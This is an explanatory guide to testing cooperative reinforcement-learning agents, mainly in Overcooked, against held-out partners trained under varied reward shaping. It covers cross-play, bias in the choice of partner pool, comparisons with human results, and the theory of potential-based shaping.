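# Evaluating cooperative agents with held-out partners trained under randomised reward shaping

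## What the test measures, and why self-play scores mislead

Cooperative reinforcement learning trains artificial agents to work as a team. The agents act in a simulated task, receive numerical rewards for what the team achieves, and adjust their behaviour to earn more. Developers usually train the members of a team together. Such teams can become very good, but their members often do badly with an outside teammate. Held-out partner evaluation measures this weakness by placing the agent being tested, called the ego agent, in teams with partners it has never encountered. Each partner learned the same task in a separate training run, with its own bonus rewards for intermediate steps, and no longer learns during the test. The score is what these mixed teams achieve.

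### The task

The usual example is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned into a research environment. Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. At every timestep, each cook picks one of six actions: move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. One game, or episode, lasted 400 timesteps in the paper's experiments.

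In the formal model, a state specifies where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots at one moment. Each agent chooses its own action, and the two actions together determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Both agents receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. This model is called a decentralised Markov decision process, or a Dec-POMDP if each agent sees only part of the state.

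A policy maps what an agent has observed to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward of an episode, though many papers discount later rewards slightly. J(A, B) is the average return when policy A controls seat 1 and policy B controls seat 2. The order matters because the two seats can have different jobs. In the Forced Coordination layout, for instance, neither cook can serve a dish alone.

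The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest possible return with that partner. Testers usually can't compute it exactly in a game of this size, so they approximate it by training a new agent with only that partner.

### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

Most cooperative tasks have several workable solutions, and both sides must choose the same one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) describe a convention, such as driving on the right, as a feature of joint behaviour that two agents need only know in order to coordinate. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, where the cooks walk around a central counter, Carroll and colleagues noticed that their agents usually expected either clockwise or counterclockwise movement for a given part of the job. When a human player went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the human gave in.

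Those agents came from self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with one fixed teammate. Because both partners change together, a habit that works early on grows stronger in both, and the agent never has to cope with the alternative. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid each other by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

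A small invented game illustrates the problem. Two cooks each choose a direction around the ring, and each cell gives the number of soups they deliver.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent goes clockwise** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ego agent goes counterclockwise** | 0 | 8 |

Suppose one training run produces agent A, which always goes clockwise, and another produces agent B, which always goes counterclockwise. Each coordinates perfectly in self-play, where A delivers 10 soups with its copy and B delivers 8 with its own, but A and B deliver none when paired with each other. B's convention is worse than A's, but neither copy of B can improve the score by switching direction alone, because that would reduce it from 8 to 0.

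Cross-play is the pairing of agents that trained separately. With two players, the cross-play score averages over both seatings:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A in seat 1, B in seat 2) + J(B in seat 1, A in seat 2)]

For the two cooks this is ½ (0 + 0) = 0. With more than two training runs, the scores form a square matrix. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the mean of the diagonal, the cross-play score as the mean of all other cells, and the gap as the difference between the two scores. In the example, these are 9, 0 and 9.

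The table also shows that a raw return can understate how well the ego agent performed. The best response to B earns 8, so an ego agent that delivers 8 soups with B has done as well as possible, although it would have delivered 10 with A. The scoring step therefore divides each return by the best-response return with that partner to give the normalised return.

### How far apart the two scores can be

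*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score at most 25 points. The researchers trained 12 agents with one strong self-play method, varying the random seed and the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

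In Overcooked, the gap depends heavily on the layout. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (*OvercookedV2*, 2025) trained ten self-play agents for each of five layouts and paired them all. They then repeated the training with one change, shown in the right-hand columns.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
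| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so agents from separate training runs learn much the same one and have no trouble playing with an unfamiliar partner. A test in Cramped Room would therefore provide very little evidence about coordination.

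The right-hand columns suggest that conventions are only part of the explanation. Gessler and colleagues collected states from games between different agents and let training episodes begin from them. Each agent still trained only with itself, so agents had no chance to develop shared conventions with each other. Even so, the gap in Forced Coordination almost vanished and the one in Counter Circuit fell from 104 to 44. Much of the original failure therefore came from partners whose slightly different timing or movement led the agent into states it had never seen, where it froze or repeated itself. A low cross-play score is good evidence that an agent fails with unfamiliar partners, but the cause may be a clash of conventions, a lack of experience, or a poor training run.

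Agents with equally high self-play scores can do well or badly in cross-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write policies as computer programs and revise them using only self-play games. On one layout of Overcooked V2, Gessler and colleagues' harder successor to Overcooked, the programs by GPT-6 Astra and the agents trained from varied starting states both averaged 161 in self-play. In cross-play, the programs scored 155 and the trained agents −55.

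### Two questions about strangers

Researchers use "zero-shot coordination" loosely for any successful cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without further training. Hu and colleagues introduced a stricter sense, in which several parties agree only on a learning algorithm, each trains its own agent, and the agents then play together. This tests the algorithm, and the natural measure is cross-play between agents from its independent training runs.

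Ad hoc teamwork drops the agreement. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set the challenge of building an agent that can join many types of teammate without coordinating beforehand, and Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, review the field that followed. The partner may come from anywhere, provided it is competent. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, make that condition exact: a partner is competent if the pair it forms with its best response reaches at least a stated return K. (They also call a partner's games with its best response "self-play", so readers should check how a paper uses the word.)

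The two problems can have different right answers. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of ten levers. Two players score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they choose differently. They have no shared labels for the levers, so under strict zero-shot coordination both should pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that two separate parties can single out. But a partner trained by self-play will have settled on one of the nine better levers, so the 0.9 lever scores nothing with it. The ego agent does best to pick among the nine at random, for an expected reward of one ninth.

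Testing an ego agent with held-out shaped partners, which differ in their bonus rewards, measures its ad hoc teamwork, meaning how much of the attainable reward it earns with competent partners that pursue the same outcome but have different habits. Ad hoc teamwork allows for small differences in reward. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes ad hoc teammates as sharing a common objective while possibly having additional goals of their own, as long as these never conflict. The test does not show whether two laboratories that ran the same algorithm would produce compatible agents.

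Cross-play between runs does not settle the ad hoc question either. Chirra and colleagues regard it as necessary but not sufficient. In the Hanabi study, one self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed, but it averaged 9.15 with human players. Chirra and colleagues are also wary of held-out populations, because a partner can be new and unusual without resembling anyone the agent will meet in use. A tester therefore has to justify the choice of partners separately for each application.

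### Base reward and shaping

The base reward is the task's own team reward, which in the kitchen is 20 points for each soup. Papers also call it the sparse reward, because a beginner may play for a long time without earning any. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for intermediate events. Carroll and colleagues used it to speed up learning. Their agents earned these rewards for placing an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and collecting the soup, and the amounts shrank to zero during training.

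Shaping can also produce variety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, define the reward of a shaped partner as

r_w = r + w · φ

where r is the base reward and φ is a list with one entry per event, recording whether that event has just occurred. The shaping weights w state how much each event adds or subtracts. The product w · φ multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. One set of weights defines one partner's training reward.

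Suppose that in training, a partner receives the base reward of 20 points for each soup delivered, plus a bonus whenever it places an onion, picks up a dish or picks up soup itself. With bonus weights of (3, 0, 0), a partner that places all three onions for a soup receives 20 + 9 = 29 points, while one that leaves the onions to its teammate receives 20. With weights of (0, 3, 5), a partner that picks up the dish and the soup receives 28. Both sets of weights reward delivering soup, but the first encourages the partner to specialise in placing onions and the second in serving. The test score includes only the base reward.

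Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, argue that such differences are realistic. Self-driving cars from several companies all aim to reach a destination, but their makers may weigh speed against safety differently. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used this type of test to compare seven training methods, pairing the trained agents with 12 held-out partners that had different behavioural preferences.

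### Three kinds of seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. "We used five seeds" can mean very different things in this kind of test.

- The **training seed** belongs to one complete training run of the ego agent. A new one shows whether the training method works reliably.
- The **partner seed** belongs to one complete training run of a partner. The same shaping weights with a new partner seed may lead to another convention.
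- The **episode seed** fixes the starting state and the chance events of a single test game.

Suppose a tester pairs five ego agents with 12 partners, in both seats, for ten episodes each. That makes 1,200 games but still only five runs of the training method. Playing more games reduces the effect of chance in individual episodes, but not the uncertainty about how a sixth run would turn out. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight seeds in one of their set-ups gave noticeably weaker agents than the rest. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) report the number of training seeds (five) separately from the number of episodes (ten) for every pairing of an ego agent with a held-out partner.

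### The steps of the test

1. Decide which strangers the ego agent should be able to work with, and choose the kind of partner accordingly.
2. Draw sets of shaping weights at random and train a partner on each.
3. Train an approximate best response to every partner.
4. Keep partners that are competent and differ from one another, and use none of them to train or tune the ego agent.
5. Freeze all policies and play every ego agent with every partner, in both seats, over many episode seeds.
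6. Record the base reward and divide it by the best-response return.
7. Compute a confidence interval that reflects the number of training runs and partners as well as the number of games.

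## Choosing the kind of partner to test against

The ranking of two training methods can reverse when the kind of partner changes, so the tester has to choose the kind of partner first.

Researchers have used seven main kinds of test partner. People are the obvious choice for an agent that will work with people. An imitation model, or human proxy, is a neural network trained on recorded games to choose the action a person would. Agents from rival methods are other researchers' ego agents, so they have already been trained to adapt to a partner. A hand-written agent follows rules written by a programmer, such as carrying only onions. A random agent picks each action by chance. The previous section covered the other two kinds, self-play agents from new seeds and shaped-reward agents.

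In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang and colleagues graded all seven.

| Kind of partner | Repeatable | Cost | Easy to extend to new tasks | Unlike the training partners | Varied | Fits the partners expected in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | High | Not graded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imitation models | Yes | Medium | Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents, new seeds | Yes | Low | Strong | No | No | No |
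| Agents from rival methods | Yes | Low | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Hand-written agents | Yes | High | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random agents | Yes | Low | Strong | Yes | No | No |
| Shaped-reward agents | Yes | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shaped-reward agents have the best mark in every column, but the researchers who gave the marks also built those agents. The marks are judgements rather than measurements, and several need qualifying.

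Besides programming effort and money, trained partners need computing time. In the card game Yokai, a single training run took Wolski and colleagues up to nine hours on one graphics processor. Human partners supply few games. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) ran 96,000 simulated episodes to compare four kinds of agent, while their planned study with 100 people would yield 8,000 episodes of teamwork. A tester also can't repeat a test with the same person under the same conditions, because players improve during a session. Unless the tester varies the order of the agents, the second agent has a more skilled partner than the first.

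Whether a held-out partner is unlike the training partners depends on how the ego agent was trained. HSP, one of the methods in the ZSC-Eval ranking, trains its ego agent with partners that have their own hidden reward functions. Shaped-reward partners are similar to those, so they are a less demanding test for HSP than for the other methods. The same caution applies to State-Blocked Coordination, which *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced. Its training partners lose reward for coming near certain states, which is also reward shaping.

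The last column is the most doubtful, because the "yes" for shaped-reward agents holds only if the designer chose the right events. ZSC-Eval acknowledges in its conclusion that rewards for hand-picked events may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet, and that a designer can hardly list every event that matters.

### How overlap distorts a ranking

A held-out partner may be new to the ego agent but still be of a kind it trained with. Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, trains self-play agents from many seeds, saves copies of each at several stages of its training, and then trains the ego agent with all the copies. If a tester pairs that ego agent with self-play agents from fresh seeds, every partner is new, but all of them came from the same procedure that produced the training partners.

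Wang and colleagues ran into this when they compared their method, ROTATE, with others. For each task they assembled 9 to 13 test partners from three sources:

- agents trained with a standard learning algorithm, with varied seeds and reward shaping
- agents from BRDiv, a method that looks for teams whose members cooperate well with each other but badly with members of other teams
- hand-written agents

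Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with the first group, probably because it had trained on similar partners, according to the ROTATE researchers. CoMeDi, which also trains with a population of partners, matched ROTATE in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, because it too scored highly with the first group.

That first group included partners with different reward shaping, so changing the bonus rewards does not guarantee a partner unlike those Fictitious Co-Play trained with. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers ran no experiment that varied only the similarity of the partners. Familiarity is also not enough for a good score, since BRDiv's own ego agents did comparatively badly overall even though the test pool contained BRDiv partners.

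The make-up of a partner pool can determine how methods rank. In an invented example, method X trained with self-play partners and method Y with a broader mixture. The tester uses six self-play partners and three hand-written ones, and the cells give normalised returns.

| | Six self-play partners | Three hand-written partners | Mean over all nine partners | Mean of the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
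| **Method X** | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| **Method Y** | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

X has the highest average score across the nine partners only because six of them are the kind it trained with. If each kind counts equally, Y comes first. Neither average is wrong, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the ranking depends on the mix of partners.

Simmons and colleagues measured how much agents' scores change between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of partner. In their task, a version of the video game Lunar Lander, the ego agent fires a spacecraft's main engine and the partner fires its side thrusters, so neither can land alone. They trained ten ego agents with each of four methods and paired them with 15 new partners from each method's procedure for making partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280.1 points with new partners of their own kind and 232.6 with the other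 three kinds. Agents from population-based training, in which each learner practises with 45 others, averaged 277.9 with their own kind and 242.9 with the others.

Part of that fall occurred because one of the four kinds of partner, which Simmons and colleagues limited to human-like reactions, was the hardest for every agent. Without that group, a rough calculation from their published averages gives the Fictitious Co-Play agents about 258 with unfamiliar kinds and the population-based agents about 268. Their falls then shrink from 48 points to about 22 and from 35 to about 10, respectively. The remaining gaps may also partly reflect differences in difficulty, which is a reason to normalise each return before comparing groups.

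Overlap is hardest to avoid when agents from rival methods serve as test partners for one another. ZSC-Eval points out that if the overlapping partners are removed, each method faces a different test. Simmons and colleagues solve this well for comparisons of two methods at a time by using only the kinds of partner that neither method trained with. On the 30 partners that met this condition, the agents trained with human-like partners beat the Fictitious Co-Play agents by 4.0 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.8 to 10.0) includes zero, so the result does not establish that either method is better.

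### When similar partners are the right ones

Strict zero-shot coordination requires partners trained with the same algorithm, and researchers usually produce them by running one program with several seeds. But real parties would each write their own program, and small technical choices can change what an agent learns. Wolski and colleagues tested whether using a single program hides the effect of these differences.

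The team used Other-Play, a method from Hu and colleagues that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between symmetrical options. They wrote 22 implementations that differed in details such as the type and depth of the neural network, the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 whose self-play scores fell below 5, and paired agents from the remaining 11.

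| Pairing in Yokai | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is only 0.04 points. If the two estimates were independent, which is only roughly true, these figures would still be compatible with a loss of about 0.3 points between implementations, a small effect for most purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether separately written versions of Other-Play will cooperate in Yokai can reasonably test different seeds of one version.

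The researchers did not test the finding on partners from other methods. One team wrote all 11 implementations, using the same algorithm and the same reward. The researchers also removed the weak implementations, though a real partner might use one. They covered one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, and they leave open whether the result holds elsewhere.

In Hanabi, agents that coordinate well with partners trained by the same method can do badly with other partners. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested six methods twice, first by pairing agents from different seeds of the same method and then by pairing them with 40 agents from four self-play methods. Off-Belief Learning, which trains an agent to interpret past moves as if they had come from a fixed reference policy, came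 first in the first test with 23.80 points out of 25. It came last in the second with 3.80, behind even plain self-play agents, which scored 7.68.

Hui and colleagues' conclusion that Off-Belief Learning lacks genuine zero-shot ability is too strong under the strict definition, which these agents met almost perfectly. The low score matters a great deal for ad hoc teamwork, at least if the strangers resemble those 40 agents. The ROTATE and Yokai findings therefore do not conflict. Similar partners are right for testing whether an algorithm produces compatible agents, but tests with them overstate how well an agent copes with different partners.

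### How well artificial partners predict results with people

ZSC-Eval also reports a human experiment. It ranks five training methods by their results with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then repeats the ranking with three kinds of artificial partner. The methods are HSP, Fictitious Co-Play, plain self-play, MEP (which rewards its training partners for varied behaviour) and COLE (which keeps adding to its pool of partners). In the table, 1 is the best rank. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking (1 for an identical order, −1 for a reversed one).

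| Kitchen and test partner | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring:** people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Shaped-reward agents | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Imitation models | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| **Counter Circuit:** people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Shaped-reward agents | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
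| Imitation models | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Shaped-reward agents did at least as well as the alternatives in both kitchens, but a ranking of only five methods provides little evidence. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. One matches the human ranking exactly, and four others differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.90. A random order has a 5/120 chance of reaching 0.90 or more. Including equally strong negative correlations gives 10/120, an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.083. The p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017, for a correlation of 1.00, 0.23 for 0.70, and 0.35 for 0.60.

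These correlations overstate how well the test works, because self-play came last with every kind of partner, including people, and finding that out doesn't require an elaborate pool of partners. When self-play is excluded, the correlations across the other four methods in the two kitchens become 0.80 and 1.00 for shaped-reward agents, 0.80 and 0.20 for imitation models, and 0.40 and −0.80 for self-play agents. Four methods can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 0.083.

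The apparent advantage of shaped-reward agents over imitation models comes from two methods swapping places in the Counter Circuit ranking. Both kinds of partner gave the same ranking in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, MEP ranked first and HSP third with imitation models, while people ranked HSP first and MEP third. HSP also ranked first with shaped-reward agents, but it had trained with similar partners and might have done well with them however people ranked it. The evidence against self-play agents looks stronger, since COLE ranked first and HSP fourth with them in Counter Circuit, while people ranked HSP first and COLE fourth. However, this evidence still comes from one kitchen and a handful of methods.

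Kang and colleagues have since run a larger comparison, though without shaped-reward test partners. They tested seven training methods in Overcooked, pairing agents with partners trained by the same method from other seeds, agents from other methods, imitation models and 40 people. The people played 60-second games without knowing which method had produced their teammate. State-Blocked Coordination, the researchers' own method, scored highest with people and with imitation models in all five kitchens, and it also did best with agents from other methods. Tests with different kinds of partner can therefore identify the same clear winner. Closely matched methods are harder to rank correctly, and the choice of partner matters more for them.

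### Does shaping reflect the designer more than the partner?

Simmons and colleagues considered using reward shaping to train their partners but rejected it. They accept that it has improved teamwork with people, but argue that it encodes the designer's bias, "driving agents into artificial niches rather than capturing authentic human variance". For example, a designer who rewards caution gets cautious partners, whether or not real people differ mainly in caution.

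Simmons and colleagues leave the reward alone and instead limit what the partner can do. The partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, on average, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After each new action, it must wait before starting another. It detects changes in speed or tilt only once they pass a threshold. Each partner learns to fly under its own limits, drawn from ranges based on research into human reactions and perception, and the differences between partners come from these limits.

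A pilot study with 20 people, all playing alone, gives the idea some support. The researchers compared 22 features of play, such as how long players held a key, and combined them into one measure of distance. The limited partners were 4.12 from the human players, while agents without limits were 7.41 away. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and the unlimited agents 6.12 times. On some features, the limits made play less like that of people. People and unlimited agents both left the controls alone 45% of the time, but the limited partners did so only 31% of the time.

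The pilot does not show that these partners are more human-like than shaped ones, because it included no shaped partners. The main study, with 100 participants, has no results yet. It had ethical approval but had not yet taken place when the paper appeared in October 2026. Each participant will play with agents from all four training methods, which should show whether the methods rank in the same order with people as they did with artificial partners. None of the four methods uses shaped-reward partners, so even a clear result will not settle the choice between shaping and human-like limits.

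Defenders of shaping reply that a tester can draw the weights at random from a published range instead of designing each partner by hand, which leaves less room for personal taste. Some bias remains, because someone still has to choose the events and the range. Limits on reaction time also involve choices, but researchers can check them against measurements of people, which is harder to do with a hidden preference for carrying onions.

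The two approaches also vary different things. Slow reactions matter a great deal in a game that runs at 50 frames a second, but they are less likely to produce one cook who prefers to fill pots and another who prefers to serve, the kind of difference shaping can create directly. Where the future partners are machines from other makers, differences in reward may even be the more realistic model, as Powell and colleagues argue. The objection is therefore stronger against a claim about people than against a claim that an agent can adjust to competent machines with different habits.

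### Hand-written and generated partners

Another criticism is that trained partners of any sort are too easy. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models meant to adapt to a partner during play from the record of earlier games, without changing their weights. The models learned from games with 80 trained partners in OvercookedV2. They did moderately better with new trained partners than with hand-written ones, and the researchers call the new trained partners a milder test. The hand-written and trained partners typically chose different actions in more than half of the situations compared. The researchers also warn that partners trained by several different methods may share the same weaknesses.

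A harder partner isn't always more informative. The benchmark has four families of hand-written partners, ranging from those that barely contribute to those that do nearly everything. On one ring-shaped layout, an ego agent that acted at random scored 38.8 with the most capable family, and the two trained models scored 40.0. With the least capable family, both trained models scored zero and the random agent scored slightly below zero. Neither family reveals much about coordination on that layout, because the score hardly depends on what the ego agent does. A hand-written partner needs to be checked for competence, as a trained one does, and also for whether good and bad ego agents get different scores with it.

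Hand-written partners remain useful for testing because they are independent of the training procedure. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different styles of play and turn them into programs, then trained ego agents with those programs. For the test, the team specified a separate set of scripted partners in advance, without using language models, and never showed those behaviours to the model. Some overlap may remain despite this careful separation, because POPGEN's ego agents had practised with partners that follow written rules, while the agents they were compared with had practised with trained neural networks. The comparison would be fairer if the test also included trained neural networks as partners.

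Language models can also write programs to serve as test partners. Chirra and colleagues started every run in a fresh session, with no access to programs from earlier runs, and paired the resulting programs with each other. Such programs take little compute to run, and their behaviour is repeatable and can be inspected. However, the models were instructed to write policies that work well with independently made partners, so the programs may be unusually easy to cooperate with. Programs from separate sessions of one language model could also share habits that another programmer's code would not have. For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used partners closer to human play: a bot that follows human conventions, and others trained on records of human games.

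### A rule for choosing and mixing partners

The claim that the tester wants to make should determine the main kind of partner.

| Claim | Main test partners | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works well with people | People | Imitation models or partners with human-like limits, to decide which agents to put in front of people |
| The training method produces compatible agents | Agents from other seeds of the same method | Agents from separately written implementations |
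| The agent adapts to competent machines with different habits | Shaped-reward agents | Hand-written agents that pass the competence check |

Testing the third claim, which the rest of this guide covers, requires more than one kind of partner. The tester should first write down how every competing method made its training partners, then include at least one kind of test partner that none of them used. The tester should also fix the number of partners of each kind before the first test game. The report should give results for each kind separately, and any overall average should weight the kinds equally unless the tester knows how often the agent will meet each kind in use.

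When two methods perform similarly, the tester should judge them by their results with a kind of partner that neither trained with. If the methods' ranking changes between kinds of partner, the tester should report both rankings and name no overall winner.

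## Why partners trained with different bonus rewards play differently

Two partners can learn the same task with the same algorithm and still develop different habits because their bonuses differed. A modest bonus can lead a partner to learn one workable convention instead of another. A large bonus can change which behaviours are optimal, so that the partner does things that make no sense under the base reward. A tester needs to know which has happened, because a partner that has settled on another convention is still a competent teammate, but one that has learned to pursue its bonus may be a poor teammate for anybody.

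### A game with two conventions

Suppose two cooks work around a long counter. Each must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pass onions across the counter (Pass) or walk around it with them (Carry). Each receives 10 points if both pass, 8 if both carry and nothing if they choose differently. During training, a cook also receives a bonus w (a penalty if w is negative) whenever it passes, whatever the other cook does. The cells give the training reward of the cook whose choices are listed in the left-hand column.

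| | Other cook passes | Other cook carries |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 10 + w | w |
| **Carry** | 0 | 8 |

If the other cook passes with probability q, Pass earns 10q + w on average and Carry earns 8(1 − q). Pass is therefore better when 10q + w > 8 − 8q, or

q > (8 − w) / 18

Now let both cooks start at q = 0.5 and gradually do more of whatever currently pays better.

| Bonus w | Pass is better when q exceeds | Value of Pass at q = 0.5 | Value of Carry at q = 0.5 | Learning goes to |
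|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.556 | 3 | 4 | Carry |
| 0 | 0.444 | 5 | 4 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.333 | 7 | 4 | Pass |

With w = −2, Carry starts 1 point ahead, and this lead grows by itself. Once q has fallen to 0.45, Pass is worth 2.5 and Carry 4.4, so the lead is 1.9. It keeps widening until both cooks always carry.

With the penalty of 2, passing is as good a convention as Carry, since two cooks who both pass would receive 10 − 2 = 8 points each, the same as for carrying. The cooks still learn to carry because half of all passes go unmatched at the beginning, and each unmatched pass loses them 2 points.

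Once the cooks have settled on a convention, it is stable if neither can gain by switching alone. Such a pair of policies is called a Nash equilibrium. If both pass, a cook who switches to Carry goes from 10 + w to 0, which is a loss if w is above −10. If both carry, a cook who switches to Pass goes from 8 to w, which is a loss if w is below 8. Both conventions are therefore stable for any w between −10 and 8. When w is 8 or more, a cook does at least as well by passing even if the other never passes. When w is below −10, the penalty makes carrying the better choice even if the other always passes.

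In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues give the bonus only to the partner, while its teammate in training receives the base reward, so the bonus has less influence. With w = −2 and q = 0.5, the partner would gain 1 point by carrying, but its teammate would gain 1 point by passing. If both learn at the same speed, these preferences cancel out and the convention they reach depends on chance. With w = −4, the partner would gain 3 points by carrying and its teammate would still gain only 1 by passing, so the pair ends up carrying.

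### Bonuses that cancel out

Some bonuses can never change what is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified their form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. Moving from state s to the next state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, once for each timestep of delay. An agent that learns alone has the same optimal policies with this bonus as without it.

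For example, let the discount factor γ be 1 and let the potential be 3 points for every onion in the pot. Each onion a cook adds earns a bonus of 3 points. When a cook takes out the finished three-onion soup, the potential drops from 9 to 0, so the bonus is −9. The cook gets rewards early, but the bonuses over the whole soup add up to zero.

The same cancellation happens in any episode. Over T timesteps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. The agent does not control the starting state s₀, so if the potential of the final state is zero, every policy receives the same total bonus from a given s₀ and the ranking of policies does not change. Without that condition on the final state, two onions left in the pot of a kitchen that closes after 400 timesteps would earn 6 points that are never taken back.

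Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward, other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, can make a bad policy optimal in some task. A designer who uses such a change needs further knowledge of the task to rule this out. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example with a bicycle. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. The rider therefore gains 1 point by moving forward and then back, and can repeat this forever. A potential-based bonus would take the 3 points back on the return move, leaving a loss of 2. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist with a bonus for moving towards the goal rode in circles around its starting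 point.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that, with several learners, potential-based bonuses leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, whether one agent receives them or all do. The guarantee is weaker than for a single learner because the bonuses can change which equilibrium the agents find.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the effect of bonus rewards with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky path, both agents must then pick the same one of two actions. A match earns 10 points and a mismatch loses 10. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action, but a mismatch is not. For each kind of bonus, they ran the training 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

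| Bonus in training | Where the agents ended up |
|---|---|
| None | On a match 72% of the time |
| Potential-based, favouring a match | On a match 100% of the time |
| Potential-based, favouring a mismatch | On the safe path |
| Not potential-based, favouring a mismatch | On a mismatch |

In the third row, a bonus changed the outcome without creating a new equilibrium. It encouraged the agents to mismatch, but a mismatch still lost them 10 points, and they went back to the safe path. In the fourth row, the agents earned a bonus of 10 points for entering the risky path and another of 30 for a mismatch, and neither was later taken back. A mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 points, a match 10 + 10 = 20 and the safe path 9, so the bonuses made mismatching, a useless behaviour, the best option.

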